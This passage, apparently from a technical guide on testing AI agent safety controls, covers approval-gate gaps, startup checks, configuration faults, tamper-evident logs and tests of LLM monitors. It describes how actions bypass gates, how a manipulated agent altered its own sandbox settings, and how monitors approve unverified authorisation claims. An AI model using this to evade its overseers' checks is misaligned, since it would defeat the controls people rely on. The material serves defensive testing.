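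A user's settings can reduce coverage further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect, such as one allowing any Python program. These rules would let most commands skip the classifier, so auto mode suspends them. A coverage test on a clean installation would miss this problem, which is a good reason to test with users' real settings.

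Other actions can also take effect while a control waits for an answer. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, another action running in parallel took effect during the pause, when an operator would reasonably expect nothing else to change. Refusing the first action would then be too late to stop the second.

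Khan demonstrated this with small fixed programs that record when each change happens, so the result does not depend on how a model behaves, though the model does affect how often a change slips through. In experiments with live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on realistic customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the gap had no effect. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that holds every change until the person decides. As long as every change went through it, the gate stopped all the violations in the tests, and it added about a millisecond per change.

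### Auditing the agent's code

Flaws in an agent's code can also let an action escape the agent's built-in checks. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for such flaws before the agent goes into use. The system maps the agent's parts and the connections between them, and marks suspected weaknesses and built-in checks on the map. It looks for paths from outside input, such as a document, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It then runs the agent with its checks active to test whether each path leads to a real security violation.

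AgentLens found 70 candidate paths in five widely used coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have since received identifiers in the public CVE register of security flaws. The test runs made a large difference on another agent, Langflow, where AgentLens found 11 flaws and a tool that only reads code found none that the researchers could confirm. The code-reading tool reported problems that were harmless in practice, such as dummy passwords in test files.

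guardscope's kernel result was a mistake in the other direction, since there the analysis suggested more protection than the product gave. In both cases only a run of the real system corrected it. When AgentLens cannot confirm a path, however, the path may be safe, or the test may not have been good enough to trigger the flaw.

Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on 20 publicly known flaws in the agent OpenClaw to estimate how much it misses. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. If the 20 were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true detection rate from 51% to 91%. The training data of the language model inside AgentLens may have included these flaws, but the model alone found at most two, so memorization probably explains little of the result.

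AgentLens confirmed 44 flaws in the five coding agents, but nobody knows how many it missed, so the count does not give a rate. guardscope can report a rate because its testers choose the 15 actions themselves and so know the total.

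## Startup checks on configuration and their fault-injection tests

Measuring coverage takes a test rig and an independent record of what happened. Confirming that the backups rule is in force on the administrator's server is much quicker, and she can do it before each weekly run. A startup check does this automatically and keeps the agent from starting if anything is wrong.

### The startup sequence

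A thorough check has eight steps:

```
startup_check():
  1  sources = every settings file and policy source
     require: every source on the expected list is present
  2  policy = merge(sources)
  3  require: no unknown keys, no contradictory settings
  4  require: hashes of policy and gate code match stored ones
  5  require: sandbox stops a write outside the work folder
  6  require: a test entry written to the log reads back intact
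  7  require: gate refuses to delete a dummy backup
  8  require: gate allows the deletion of a dummy old log
  if any requirement fails: alert the administrator and exit
  otherwise: start the agent
```

The first two steps are needed because a harness usually reads several files. Claude Code combines settings from the organisation, the command line, the project and the user. An organisation can deliver its settings in several ways. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that by default Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked of these sources that contains any policy and ignores the rest without a warning. If an administrator put the backups rule in a correct file in the correct folder, it would still have no effect on a machine that already receives a policy from Anthropic's servers. Someone has to run a status command to see which sources were skipped.

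For step 4, the stored hashes (digests) must be somewhere the agent cannot write. Jing did this for the gate's 1,635 lines of code and its 17-rule policy file. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was approved, so this check will miss any error that was already in the file at that point.

Steps 7 and 8 are the known-deny probe and a known-allow probe, which serves as the positive control.

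Suppose the administrator typed "dney" instead of "deny" above the backups rule, and her harness ignores unrecognised keys. The check would stop at the first failure, but it is useful to see what every step would have found.

| Step | Result with the misspelt key |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the sources | Passes, because the file is there |
| 2. Merge them | Produces a policy with one rule, the permission to delete files more than 90 days old |
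| 3. Reject unknown keys | Fails on "dney" |
| 4. Compare hashes | Fails if the typo is newer than the stored hash, passes if it is older |
| 5. Test the sandbox | Passes |
| 6. Test the log | Passes |
| 7. Known-deny probe | Fails if the dummy backup is more than 90 days old, passes if it is newer |
| 8. Known-allow probe | Passes |

The mutation tests showed that the gate would refuse to delete a new dummy backup even without the backups rule. The administrator should therefore use an old dummy backup or require the refusal message to cite that rule.

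Step 3 would not help if she had spelt the key correctly but written "/backup" instead of "/backups". Every key would be valid and a hash stored after the mistake would match, so only the known-deny probe would fail.

### A started process is not a working control

Checking at startup that the gate's process is running is not enough, because the process can start before it has loaded its policy, or keep running after part of it has failed to load. The runner in guardscope, the framework for measuring coverage, therefore sets up the harness and the control, then sends one action that the loaded policy must refuse. Measurement begins only after the control has refused the action and its record of the refusal has appeared in the logs guardscope collects. This probe tests policy loading, the decision and the route to the log together.

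Toyoda and colleagues added the test to protect their results. If measurement began before a control was ready, guardscope would classify actions as bypassing that control, and the error would not be visible in the results. They also had the runner determine when to begin, so that the check doesn't rely on a control's own report that it is ready.

Passing the test is weak evidence of coverage. ActPlane, the control that works inside the kernel, must have passed it, since its run went ahead, but it then missed eight of the 15 actions. A startup probe tests only the route it takes, so the administrator needs one for each route she relies on.

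The probe must also run the same way as the agent's commands. Anthropic describes testing Claude Code's sandbox by having the agent try to create a file in the user's home folder. The user has to ask the agent to run the command, because commands that users type themselves at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox and so don't test it.

A probe that appears blocked may have failed for a reason unrelated to the sandbox. In early versions of Jing's sandbox tests, some commands never reached the agent, one script never ran, and a missing environment variable produced a "path not found" error. A command that never runs leaves the dummy file untouched, just as if the sandbox had stopped it. Each problem initially gave Jing a plausible but wrong number.

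The probe should also do no harm if the control is broken. When Jing ran test commands with the sandbox off, two of them unexpectedly reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A check that ran after each case detected the loss, and Jing restored an identical copy. A startup probe runs before anyone knows whether the gate works, so its target should be a disposable file.

Similar problems arise when a language model does the checking. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look for faults in cloud systems, and made one of the agents' tools silently return nothing. This reduced a standard agent's success at detecting faults from 50% to 40%. Their own system must check each property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion. Across all tasks, it succeeded 50.0% of the time with a broken tool, compared with 27.3% for the standard agent. It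 also did better when every tool worked (43.8% compared with 28.0%), and they attribute most of that gain to dividing the work between two agents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that empty results mislead a checker, but weaker evidence that using a second tool solves the problem.

### Breaking the preconditions on purpose

A startup check is also software, and it always passes on a healthy machine. To find out whether it would stop the agent on an unhealthy one, a tester has to use fault injection. Unlike mutation testing, fault injection breaks something the check depends on, to see whether the check detects the damage.

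Jing's benchmark contains 32 such cases. In some, the policy file is missing or corrupt. In others, the gate cannot write to its log, or the file describing the agent's intended action is unreadable or malformed. In the rest, the script the agent tries to run is missing.

The system failed closed in 28 of the 32 cases (87.5%). Because Jing chose the cases, this rate does not predict how often a fault on another machine would stop the agent. The four cases in which the system carried on are more useful, because each exposes a specific defect to repair.

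The rate later fell to 81.2% (26 of 32), although the gate had not become any less strict. The program had gained a new way of writing data, but the fault injection still blocked only the old one. In the affected cases, the system therefore had no fault to respond to and correctly kept working, which the benchmark counted as a failure to fail closed. When Jing extended the injection to the new route, the rate returned to 87.5%.

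A fault-injection test should use a request that the gate normally allows. Suppose a tester tries to make the log unwritable, to check that the gate then refuses requests. If the injection does nothing and the tester requests the deletion of a backup, the gate still refuses, because the backups rule forbids the request, and the test passes even though the fault was never present. If the tester instead requests the deletion of an old log, the gate allows it, and the test fails, which exposes the faulty injection. The tester should confirm that the request succeeds without the fault, then inject the fault and confirm independently that it is present, for instance by trying to write to the log directly, and only then check that the gate refuses the request.

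### Self-tests in older standards

Requirements for startup checks long predate AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for information systems. Control SI-6 requires an organisation to verify that its chosen security functions work correctly. The organisation decides whether to do this at moments such as startup and restart, when an authorised user commands it, at regular intervals, or in some combination. If a test fails, the system must alert named people and then shut down, restart or take another action the organisation has specified.

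SI-6 leaves the choice of functions and tests to the organisation. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data), is more specific. A module must check its own code for changes before it begins work. It must also test each cryptographic algorithm before using it, typically by processing a known input and comparing the result with a stored answer. If a test fails, the module enters an error state in which it performs no cryptographic operations.

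Two details of the standard apply well to agents. A module that uses an algorithm to check its own code must test that algorithm first. And if a module can also pass data through unencrypted, it must test the logic that switches this on. For an agent, the equivalent would be testing the logic that allows a command to run outside the sandbox.

Passing a known-answer test is much better evidence that a cipher works than that a policy gate does. Almost any error in a cipher's code will make the output wrong for almost any input, but a gate can give the right answer for every folder except one, so a single correct refusal leaves most of its policy untested.

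### What current agents do with a broken configuration

Claude Code handles different faults differently. The table shows the behaviour Anthropic documents for managed settings, which an organisation deploys and individual users cannot normally override.

| Fault | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The settings file is not valid JSON, the text format it uses | Refuses to start, even if another source supplies a valid policy |
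| The file is missing | Starts without it |
| The operating system denies permission to read the file, and no other source supplies a policy | Starts without it and records the failure |
| Another error prevents reading, and no other source supplies a policy | Exits |
| One permission rule is invalid | Skips that rule with a warning and applies the rest |
| The whole list of deny rules is unreadable | Starts, but withholds the allow rules in the same block |
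| The setting that requires a working sandbox has an invalid value | Ignores the setting and starts |

A damaged policy file stops the agent, but a deleted one does not. Similarly, OpenClaw's *Configuration* says that OpenClaw refuses to start if its settings file contains an unknown key, such as "dney", but uses defaults its developers consider safe if the whole file is missing. Both choices are reasonable for programs that many people run without a settings file. However, the harness can't detect that this server was supposed to have a backups rule, so step 1 of the startup check needs its own list of expected sources.

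If Claude Code cannot read the deny list at all, it also drops the permission to delete old files, so the agent does not get the permission without the restrictions written beside it. But if only the backups rule is malformed, Claude Code skips that rule and keeps the permission, and the agent could delete old backups. The known-deny probe in step 7 would catch this. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value could make Claude Code discard nearly all of an organisation's sandbox settings, so a startup check should confirm the version too.

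The last row of the table matters because a mistyped setting can lead Claude Code to run commands without a sandbox. The sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but the machine lacks a package it needs, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. An administrator can require it to exit instead, but if she mistypes the value of that setting, Claude Code discards it and still runs commands unsandboxed on a machine without the package. Claude Code warns about the invalid value, but in runs without a person present, the warning goes only to the program's error output, where someone has to look for it. The sandbox test in step 5 would catch the combination of a mistyped setting and a missing package.

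Both products also include commands that inspect the configuration. Claude Code's "doctor" command lists the entries it has dropped. A separate status command shows which settings files it loaded, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't show which file supplied each value. The audit in OpenClaw's *Security CLI* looks for settings that are valid but probably don't do what their author wanted. For example, it warns about:

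- sandbox settings on a machine where the sandbox is off
- entries in one deny list that can never match, because the list accepts only exact command names
- a configuration that disables the tools for editing files but still lets the agent run shell commands without a sandbox that limits file access

The second warning would help an administrator who wrote a pattern such as "delete anything in backups" where OpenClaw expects the name of a command. The third warning describes a general mistake, since a shell command can change a file just as an editing tool can.

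OpenClaw's ordinary audit only reads settings and files. A deeper mode adds tests of the running system, but OpenClaw doesn't guarantee that they are complete. The ordinary audit checks the version of Node, the software that runs OpenClaw, for missing security patches. However, it checks only the copy running the audit, and the agent may be using another. Administrators can hide warnings they have accepted, but OpenClaw then adds a notice that the report is filtered, and nobody can hide that notice.

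Codex does a limited check when it loads rules, testing them against the examples they include. This is closer to a known-deny probe than either audit is, because it runs the matching code on actual commands. But it doesn't show that the harness acts on the result.

### Settings that arrive with a project

Besides the administrator's and user's settings, coding agents read settings from the project folder, so that a team can share them. Anyone who downloads a project also downloads its settings, which a stranger may have written to give the agent more freedom.

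Joshi describes three ways to handle such files. A harness can merge every source, which lets a project grant itself permissions. It can accept looser settings only from the user's own files, which is safe but inconvenient for teams. Or it can wait until the user says they trust the folder. Claude Code mostly takes the third approach. It applies a project's allow rules only after the user trusts the folder, but applies its deny rules immediately. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex loads none of a project's settings until the user trusts it. This is simpler to reason about, but it also delays any restrictions in those settings.

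Besides adding allow rules, a project can loosen a policy by adding folders, changing the default permission mode, altering the sandbox or setting environment variables. Anthropic has closed gaps of this kind in Claude Code. Before version 2.1.257, a project file could select the mode that skips permission questions. Before version 2.1.285, a project could switch the option to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox back on after the user had switched it off. To find such gaps, Joshi's test puts a loosening value in each kind of settings file, one setting at a time, and checks that nothing changes before the user trusts the folder.

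Trusting a folder activates all its allow rules at once. A startup check can help the user decide whether to trust the folder by comparing the merged policy with and without the project's files and showing what would become permitted.

### The price of refusing to start

Every requirement in a startup check can also fail by mistake. Suppose each of the eight steps raises a false alarm once in 1,000 starts, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

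1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

At this rate, one server that runs weekly has a false alarm every two or three years, while 500 developers who each start an agent once a day have about four blocked starts a day. The larger danger is a shared fault, such as a faulty policy file sent to all 500 machines, because a strict check would stop all of them at once.

Anthropic says it ignores an invalid value in the setting that requires a sandbox because one typo could otherwise lock out an entire organisation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a lockout immediately and the administrator could correct the typo within the hour, whereas a missing sandbox can go unnoticed for months. The lockout is clearly the better failure for an agent that can delete backups, but it may not be for one that only answers questions about documents.

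Ignoring a damaged setting can be safer than reading it in the strictest way. For example, Claude Code has a setting that disables all hooks, which are programs it runs at fixed points in its work. Claude Code ignores an invalid value for this setting, because disabling every hook would also disable those the organisation installed, some of which may be safety checks.

A harness can start with reduced permissions, as Claude Code does when it withholds allow rules, rather than starting normally or not at all. If a person is present, the agent then has to ask for approval more often. The clean-up job runs at night with nobody to ask, so the result is much the same as not starting. A harness can also restore the last working configuration. OpenClaw keeps a copy but restores it only when someone runs a repair command. Automatic restoration would keep more agents running, but it could also bring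 back a permission that the administrator had just removed.

### Changes after the check

A startup check covers only the configuration at launch, which can change while the agent is running. Claude Code applies most edits to its settings files without a restart. An organisation can block outdated versions from starting, but a session that is already open can continue for weeks on the old version. The agent may also change its own settings. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) records a flaw that let a manipulated agent alter protected settings after startup, including the sandbox policy. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* traces a similar flaw to a list of protected settings that was missing newer ones.

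The administrator can have Claude Code repeat the check each time it detects an edit to a settings file. A new policy from the organisation's online console or device-management system doesn't trigger the check, so she would have to run it on a schedule to cover those changes.

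## Experiments on whether command logs are complete and unaltered

Step 6 of the startup check writes one test entry to the log and reads it back. This test doesn't show whether the log records everything once the agent is working, or whether anyone has changed its entries since. If backups disappear a month later, the administrator will depend on that log to find out how.

### What an entry must contain

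An entry for one of the agent's deletions might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4182, 02:00:07 UTC |
| Who acted | The clean-up agent, under its own account |
| Exact command | Delete /logs/web-server-july.log |
| Decision and reason | Allowed, under the permission to delete files more than 90 days old |
| Policy version | Digest of the policy file in force |
| Human approval | None required |
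| Result | File deleted |

NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires log entries to establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine adds the decision, its relevant inputs, the policy version and any human approval. The administrator may have edited the rules since the decision, so without the policy version an investigator can't tell whether the gate made a mistake or correctly applied an older rule.

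Each log entry needs to contain the whole command, because the word "delete" alone doesn't show whether the target was a log or a backup. If the command runs a script, the entry should also include the script's digest, since the file may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

### Before the command and after it

An entry written before the command runs, as in Joshi's harness, leaves a trace even if the machine crashes, but it can't include the result. The harness should therefore write an intent entry with everything except the result, flush it to disk, run the command, and then write an outcome entry with the same number.

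If the harness crashes after logging a command's intent but before logging its outcome, the command may never have started, may have stopped halfway or may have finished. When the harness restarts, it should look for intents with no outcome and find out what happened before retrying. For a deletion, it can check whether the file still exists. For a bank transfer, it has to ask the bank, because repeating the command could pay twice, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

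Jing's four-role system writes separate records for the gate's decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of each action. Its auditor looks for actions that remain unresolved.

### A hash chain with three entries

An investigator needs a log that is unaltered, complete and readable in time. A method that ensures one of these properties may not help with the other two.

A hash chain exposes alterations. Beside each record, the harness stores a hash, or digest, calculated from that record and the previous hash:

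h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each hash depends on every record before it, so a tester can recompute the hashes from the records and look for the first one that differs from the stored value.

A toy version shows the arithmetic. Let numbers stand for the records, let h(0) be 0, and let H(a, r) be the remainder when 5a + r is divided by 97. For the records 12, 45 and 30, the hashes are:

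h(1) = 5 × 0 + 12 = 12
h(2) = 5 × 12 + 45 = 105, remainder 8
h(3) = 5 × 8 + 30 = 70

| What happened to the log | Records found | Stored hashes | Recomputed hashes | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 45, 30 | 12, 8, 70 | 12, 8, 70 | Yes |
| Someone changed entry 2 | 12, 46, 30 | 12, 8, 70 | 12, 9, 75 | No |
| Someone removed entry 2 | 12, 30 | 12, 70 | 12, 90 | No |
| Someone removed entry 3 | 12, 45 | 12, 8 | 12, 8 | Yes |
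| The harness never wrote entry 2 | 12, 30 | 12, 90 | 12, 90 | Yes |

With the toy function, anyone can find a different record with the same hash (for example, 142 has the same hash as 45). Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern function such as SHA-256.

If the administrator keeps a copy of the latest hash, 70, on another machine, she can also detect the removal of entry 3. She could detect a change to entry 2 even if someone recalculated all the later hashes, because the chain would now end in 75. But a copy doesn't help her detect that an entry was never written. The harness calculated its hashes from two records, so the latest hash was 90 and a copy would match it.

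### Entries lost when several programs write at once

Jing's main benchmark handled one action at a time. In the three most complete variants of the system, the log contained all four records of every action. Jing then had several programs write to the log simultaneously. With two programs, 9.66% of the records were lost, compared with 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing also found 12 torn lines, which contained only part of a record or a mixture of several.

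This kind of loss can occur when two programs find the end of the file at the same moment and both write there, so one entry overwrites the other. Jing's log was outside the agent's reach, which protected it from tampering but not from overwriting of this kind. A hash chain might not have helped either, because if both programs link their entries to the same previous hash, the remaining entry still has a valid link.

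Jing's repair uses a lock so that only one program can write at a time, and forces each record onto the disk in a single operation. No records were lost in tests with one, two, four and eight writers, each repeated five times. Each write took about 4.5 times as long.

The loss rates depend on how often writes collide, so they don't predict how much another system would lose. The administrator's clean-up agent, which runs one command at a time, might never lose an entry. A company with eight agents sharing a log has a much higher risk of losing entries, but a test with a single agent would show no losses.

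The program that read the log skipped any line it could not parse and gave no warning, so a torn line also disappeared from the reports. Jing concludes that a separate health check must count the malformed lines.

Lookups also slowed as the log grew during a day-long run, where every 10,000 extra lines added about 50 milliseconds to an operation. After Jing changed how the system read the log, this fell to 25 milliseconds. Part of the remaining delay came from the test program, which read the whole log in three places just to fetch the last record. After that was fixed, the added delay fell to 4.6 milliseconds. The final run lasted only six hours, so the estimate of how much delay came from the system and how much from the test program is approximate.

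Jing recommends indexing the log or splitting it into segments. If the log is also a hash chain, each new segment should begin with the last hash of the previous one, or someone could remove a whole segment unnoticed.

### Finding entries that were never written

Sequence numbers can reveal a lost entry. If the harness numbers each request on arrival, a log that jumps from 4181 to 4183 is missing an entry. A harness that assigns the number only when it writes the entry will leave no gap when a write fails. Numbers also preserve the order of entries when the clock is too coarse to separate them, a problem that NIST mentions.

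The log also needs copies outside the agent's reach. NIST's catalogue describes transferring logs to a different system and writing them to media whose hardware prevents overwriting. Tape with a write-protect switch doesn't qualify, because someone can flip the switch. If the harness sends a copy only once an hour, an intruder can still alter up to an hour of entries.

Neither sequence numbers nor copies reveal an action that never reached the gate. To find such actions, the administrator needs to reconcile the log with an independent record, such as the kernel's. Suppose the independent record contains 1,000 deletions, the log has matching entries for 900, and 60 sequence numbers are missing. If all 60 belong to deletions that went ahead, the harness lost 60 entries and the other 40 deletions probably bypassed the gate. She would prevent further losses with a lock, and further bypasses with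 a sandbox or a control placed elsewhere.

A deletion that appears in the log but not in the independent record also needs an explanation. The command may have failed, or the independent record may be incomplete.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

A tester can also create the independent record by performing a known list of actions. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers made several administrative changes to a test agent and waited 24 hours for late entries. They then compared the log with the events that Microsoft's documentation lists and found that four types of event were missing.

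Datadog reported the gap in September 2025, and in October it confirmed that Microsoft had fixed all four. In November two were missing again. They were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem, so the cause may be particular to Datadog's set-up. Even so, the result of the October retest stopped being accurate within weeks.

The other gap concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security company Pistachio, noticed that the audit log sometimes didn't show which file Copilot had summarised. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he found the problem by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had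 publicly described the problem in August 2024.

Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August 2025. It did not assign a CVE identifier, saying that customers had nothing to install and that the flaw was rated below "critical". It also told him it did not plan to inform customers. On 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) described a retest in which the log did list the files. The retest covered only one request, but its result is consistent with Microsoft's account.

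The fix corrected only new entries, so Microsoft's reasoning, which makes sense for a flaw that ends when the fix arrives, does not fit this one. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 would still be relying on the old entries, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of them lack a file name.

Comparing this log with known requests revealed the flaw, and any customer could have done that. A hash chain would not have detected it, because nobody had altered the log. Sequence numbers might not have helped either, since heise online describes an entry that existed but was empty.

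### From a list of events to their causes

Even a complete log may not show why the agent did something. If the agent read a note calling the backups folder obsolete and then deleted the folder, the log would record both steps but not whether the note caused the deletion. Provenance tracing adds these connections. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, represents a run as a graph whose links show, for example, which step produced a piece of text and which later steps used it.

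Wang and colleagues distinguish links by their origin, because some deserve more trust than others. An instrumented link, such as a record that the agent opened the note, comes directly from the harness. An inferred link is a later judgement by a person or a model. A declared link is the agent's own account of its reasons. They consider this kind the weakest, since a model may cite a source it did not use. An investigator could test whether the note caused the deletion by running the agent several times with the note and several times without it.

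Wang and colleagues separately grade how well a system protects its records, which may be merely logged, tamper-evident, or attested, meaning that someone can vouch for them with proof. None of the descriptions of logging and provenance systems they compared reported tamper-evidence, signing or attestation, though some systems may have protections that their descriptions leave out. They also chose the 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, so the result may not hold for the whole field. Still, it suggests that researchers have worked much harder on recording what agents do than on protecting the records.

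### Signed receipts

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes signing a receipt for every tool call. A wrapper between the agent and its tools computes a hash of the call's arguments, forwards the call, and computes a hash of the result. A separate service then signs the receipt:

R(i) = ⟨id, tool, hash of arguments, hash of result, time, signature⟩

If someone changes a receipt, its signature no longer matches. Small programs and models called audit agents check the receipts against a written statement of what the agent may do. When they find a violation, the system can ask the agent for an explanation, pause it or block its tools.

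Gupta tested the system in 150 episodes. The table in the paper gives these averages:

| System | Time to detect a violation | Episodes fully reconstructed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 35.4 s | 62% | 15% |
| Ordinary log monitoring | 21.8 s | 73% | 12% |
| Signed receipts and audit agents | 11.9 s | 85% | 9% |

These results are hard to rely on because the paper's text doesn't match its table. The text reports a 12.4% reduction in detection time compared with log monitoring, but the times in the table imply 45%. The text gives about six seconds to stop a violation after detection, but the table gives 9.2. The text also reports a false alarm rate below 7%.

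Gupta defines the reconstruction figures as the share of episodes in which signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions, yet the system with no verifier scored 62%. It is also unclear why 15% of episodes could not be reconstructed if every tool call left a receipt, as the design is supposed to ensure. The experiment offers some support for watching agents more closely, but little for the claim that no action can go unrecorded.

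Signing a false record also does not correct it. Joshi's harness reported a command as aborted while it was still running, and a signed receipt would have contained the same error.

### Logging duties in standards and law

AU-5, one of two controls in NIST's catalogue that deal directly with damaged logs, requires a system to alert named people within a set time when logging fails, and to take whatever further action the organisation has chosen. That action may be to shut the system down, overwrite the oldest entries or stop logging. An optional addition calls for a full or partial shutdown, or reduced operation, unless another logging system can take over. For an agent that deletes files, pausing until the log works again is the safer choice.

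AU-9 requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert someone if they detect any of these. It also covers the log's settings, so an agent's ability to switch off logging should count as a violation even if the agent can't change or delete any entries.

AU-5 helps only if the system detects the failure. Jing's programs lost nearly a third of their records silently, so there was nothing to trigger an alert. An organisation could formally satisfy the control and still need to reconcile its records regularly.

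NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI systems and plans separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. When NIST updated the project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, in October 2026, the only draft available for download covered predictive AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government usage.

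Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of these logs, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the requirement's original starting date as 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that count as high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

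An agent that only clears old files from a server would probably not be high-risk, so the article would not apply to it. The article's general requirements concern the ability to record relevant events and don't specify a hash chain, an outside copy or a test for missing entries.

### The price of a fuller log

Short entries need little storage. The 50,000 entries that Jing expects in a month or two would take up about 50 megabytes at one kilobyte each. If the harness also kept 100 kilobytes of output from every command, the total would be about 5 gigabytes. NIST advises organisations to plan for log storage and suggests a warning before space runs out, because a full disk can stop logging.

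Keeping a complete log can conflict with protecting privacy. A command may name a patient or a customer, and NIST notes that even the times of entries can reveal personal information. It recommends recording only the personal details the organisation needs. Commands can also contain passwords, which are then copied to every machine that stores the log. The harness can avoid this by fetching the password from a separate store when the command runs, so the command and its log entry contain only the password's name.

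Gupta's receipts store hashes instead of the text, which keeps most secrets out of the log. But an investigator who has only the receipt can't read the command and can only check whether a command someone shows her matches the hash.

Removing personal details from a hash-chained log looks the same as tampering. One solution is to keep the sensitive text outside the chain and include only a digest of the text combined with a random value. The organisation can then delete both the text and the random value, and the chain remains valid. The random value prevents anyone from recovering a short text, such as a name, by trying likely candidates.

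Complete logs can also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros reports the law firm Redgrave's warning that if records show Copilot opened files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot only consulted them briefly during a search.

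## Tests of monitors that are themselves AI models

Even a complete, unaltered log is of little use until someone reads it. The administrator's agents might run thousands of commands a day, far more than she can review, so she could use a language model as her monitor.

She has to test this monitor somewhat differently from her gate. The gate is ordinary code, so she can reproduce a wrong answer and fix the bug. A language model may answer differently when given the same case again, as the models in Jing's experiment often did. Its verdict can also change with the other information it receives about the action. One correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works, and testers have to estimate how often it is wrong.

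A monitor's sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that trigger an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do. Its precision is the share of alerts triggered by harmful actions.

### Why counting alerts doesn't reveal a failing monitor

Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one month its sensitivity falls from 95% to 50%.

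| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 95 | 50 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 50 |
| False alerts (1% of 99,900) | 999 | 999 |
| All alerts | 1,094 | 1,049 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 4.8% |

The monitor now misses ten times as many harmful actions, but the number of alerts has dropped by only 4%. The monthly number of false alerts typically varies by about 30 by chance, so a drop of 45 would not stand out. Precision has nearly halved, but the administrator would know this only if people investigated the alerts and recorded what they found. Even then, fewer true alerts could mean that the agents had behaved better.

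Planting known-bad cases removes this ambiguity. The administrator adds 100 records of actions she knows are harmful, such as deleting a backup, to the monitor's input. The monitor should flag about 95 of them when it works and about 50 after the failure, a difference far too large to be chance. Detecting smaller declines takes more cases. A fall from 95% to 90% would be hard to distinguish from chance with 100 cases but obvious with 1,000. She should also plant harmless cases as controls.

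### Hu's experiment with a missing note

A planted case tests the monitor on information the tester supplies, but in real use another model may have summarised the information before the monitor receives it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied what happens when a summary keeps the claim that an action is authorised but omits the note that nobody has verified the claim.

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and 16 harmless ones as controls. Eleven models judged four versions of each action, which differed only in the information about authorisation. The table shows how often five of the models approved the risky actions.

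| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the note | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the note, these models approved an unverified claim almost as readily as a verified one. However, Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions even when nobody claimed authorisation, so most of its jump from 9% to 98% comes from losing the warning. The claim itself adds only 23 points. Mistral-7B approved nearly everything even with the note, so its approval didn't rise when the note was removed.

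The note did not help every model tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B approved 70% of the harmless actions without the note and 40% with it, so the model had become more cautious about everything.

Removing the note also removed the name of the agent making the claim, so Hu tested different wordings. When the text said only that the requester had reported the authorisation, Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the risky actions, but Llama-3.1-8B approved only 19%. Naming the source therefore makes some models cautious but not others. When Hu added claims of authorisation to harmful or unsafe requests from two existing benchmarks, average approval rose from 15.6% to 29.8% on one and from 53.0% to 73.5% on the other.

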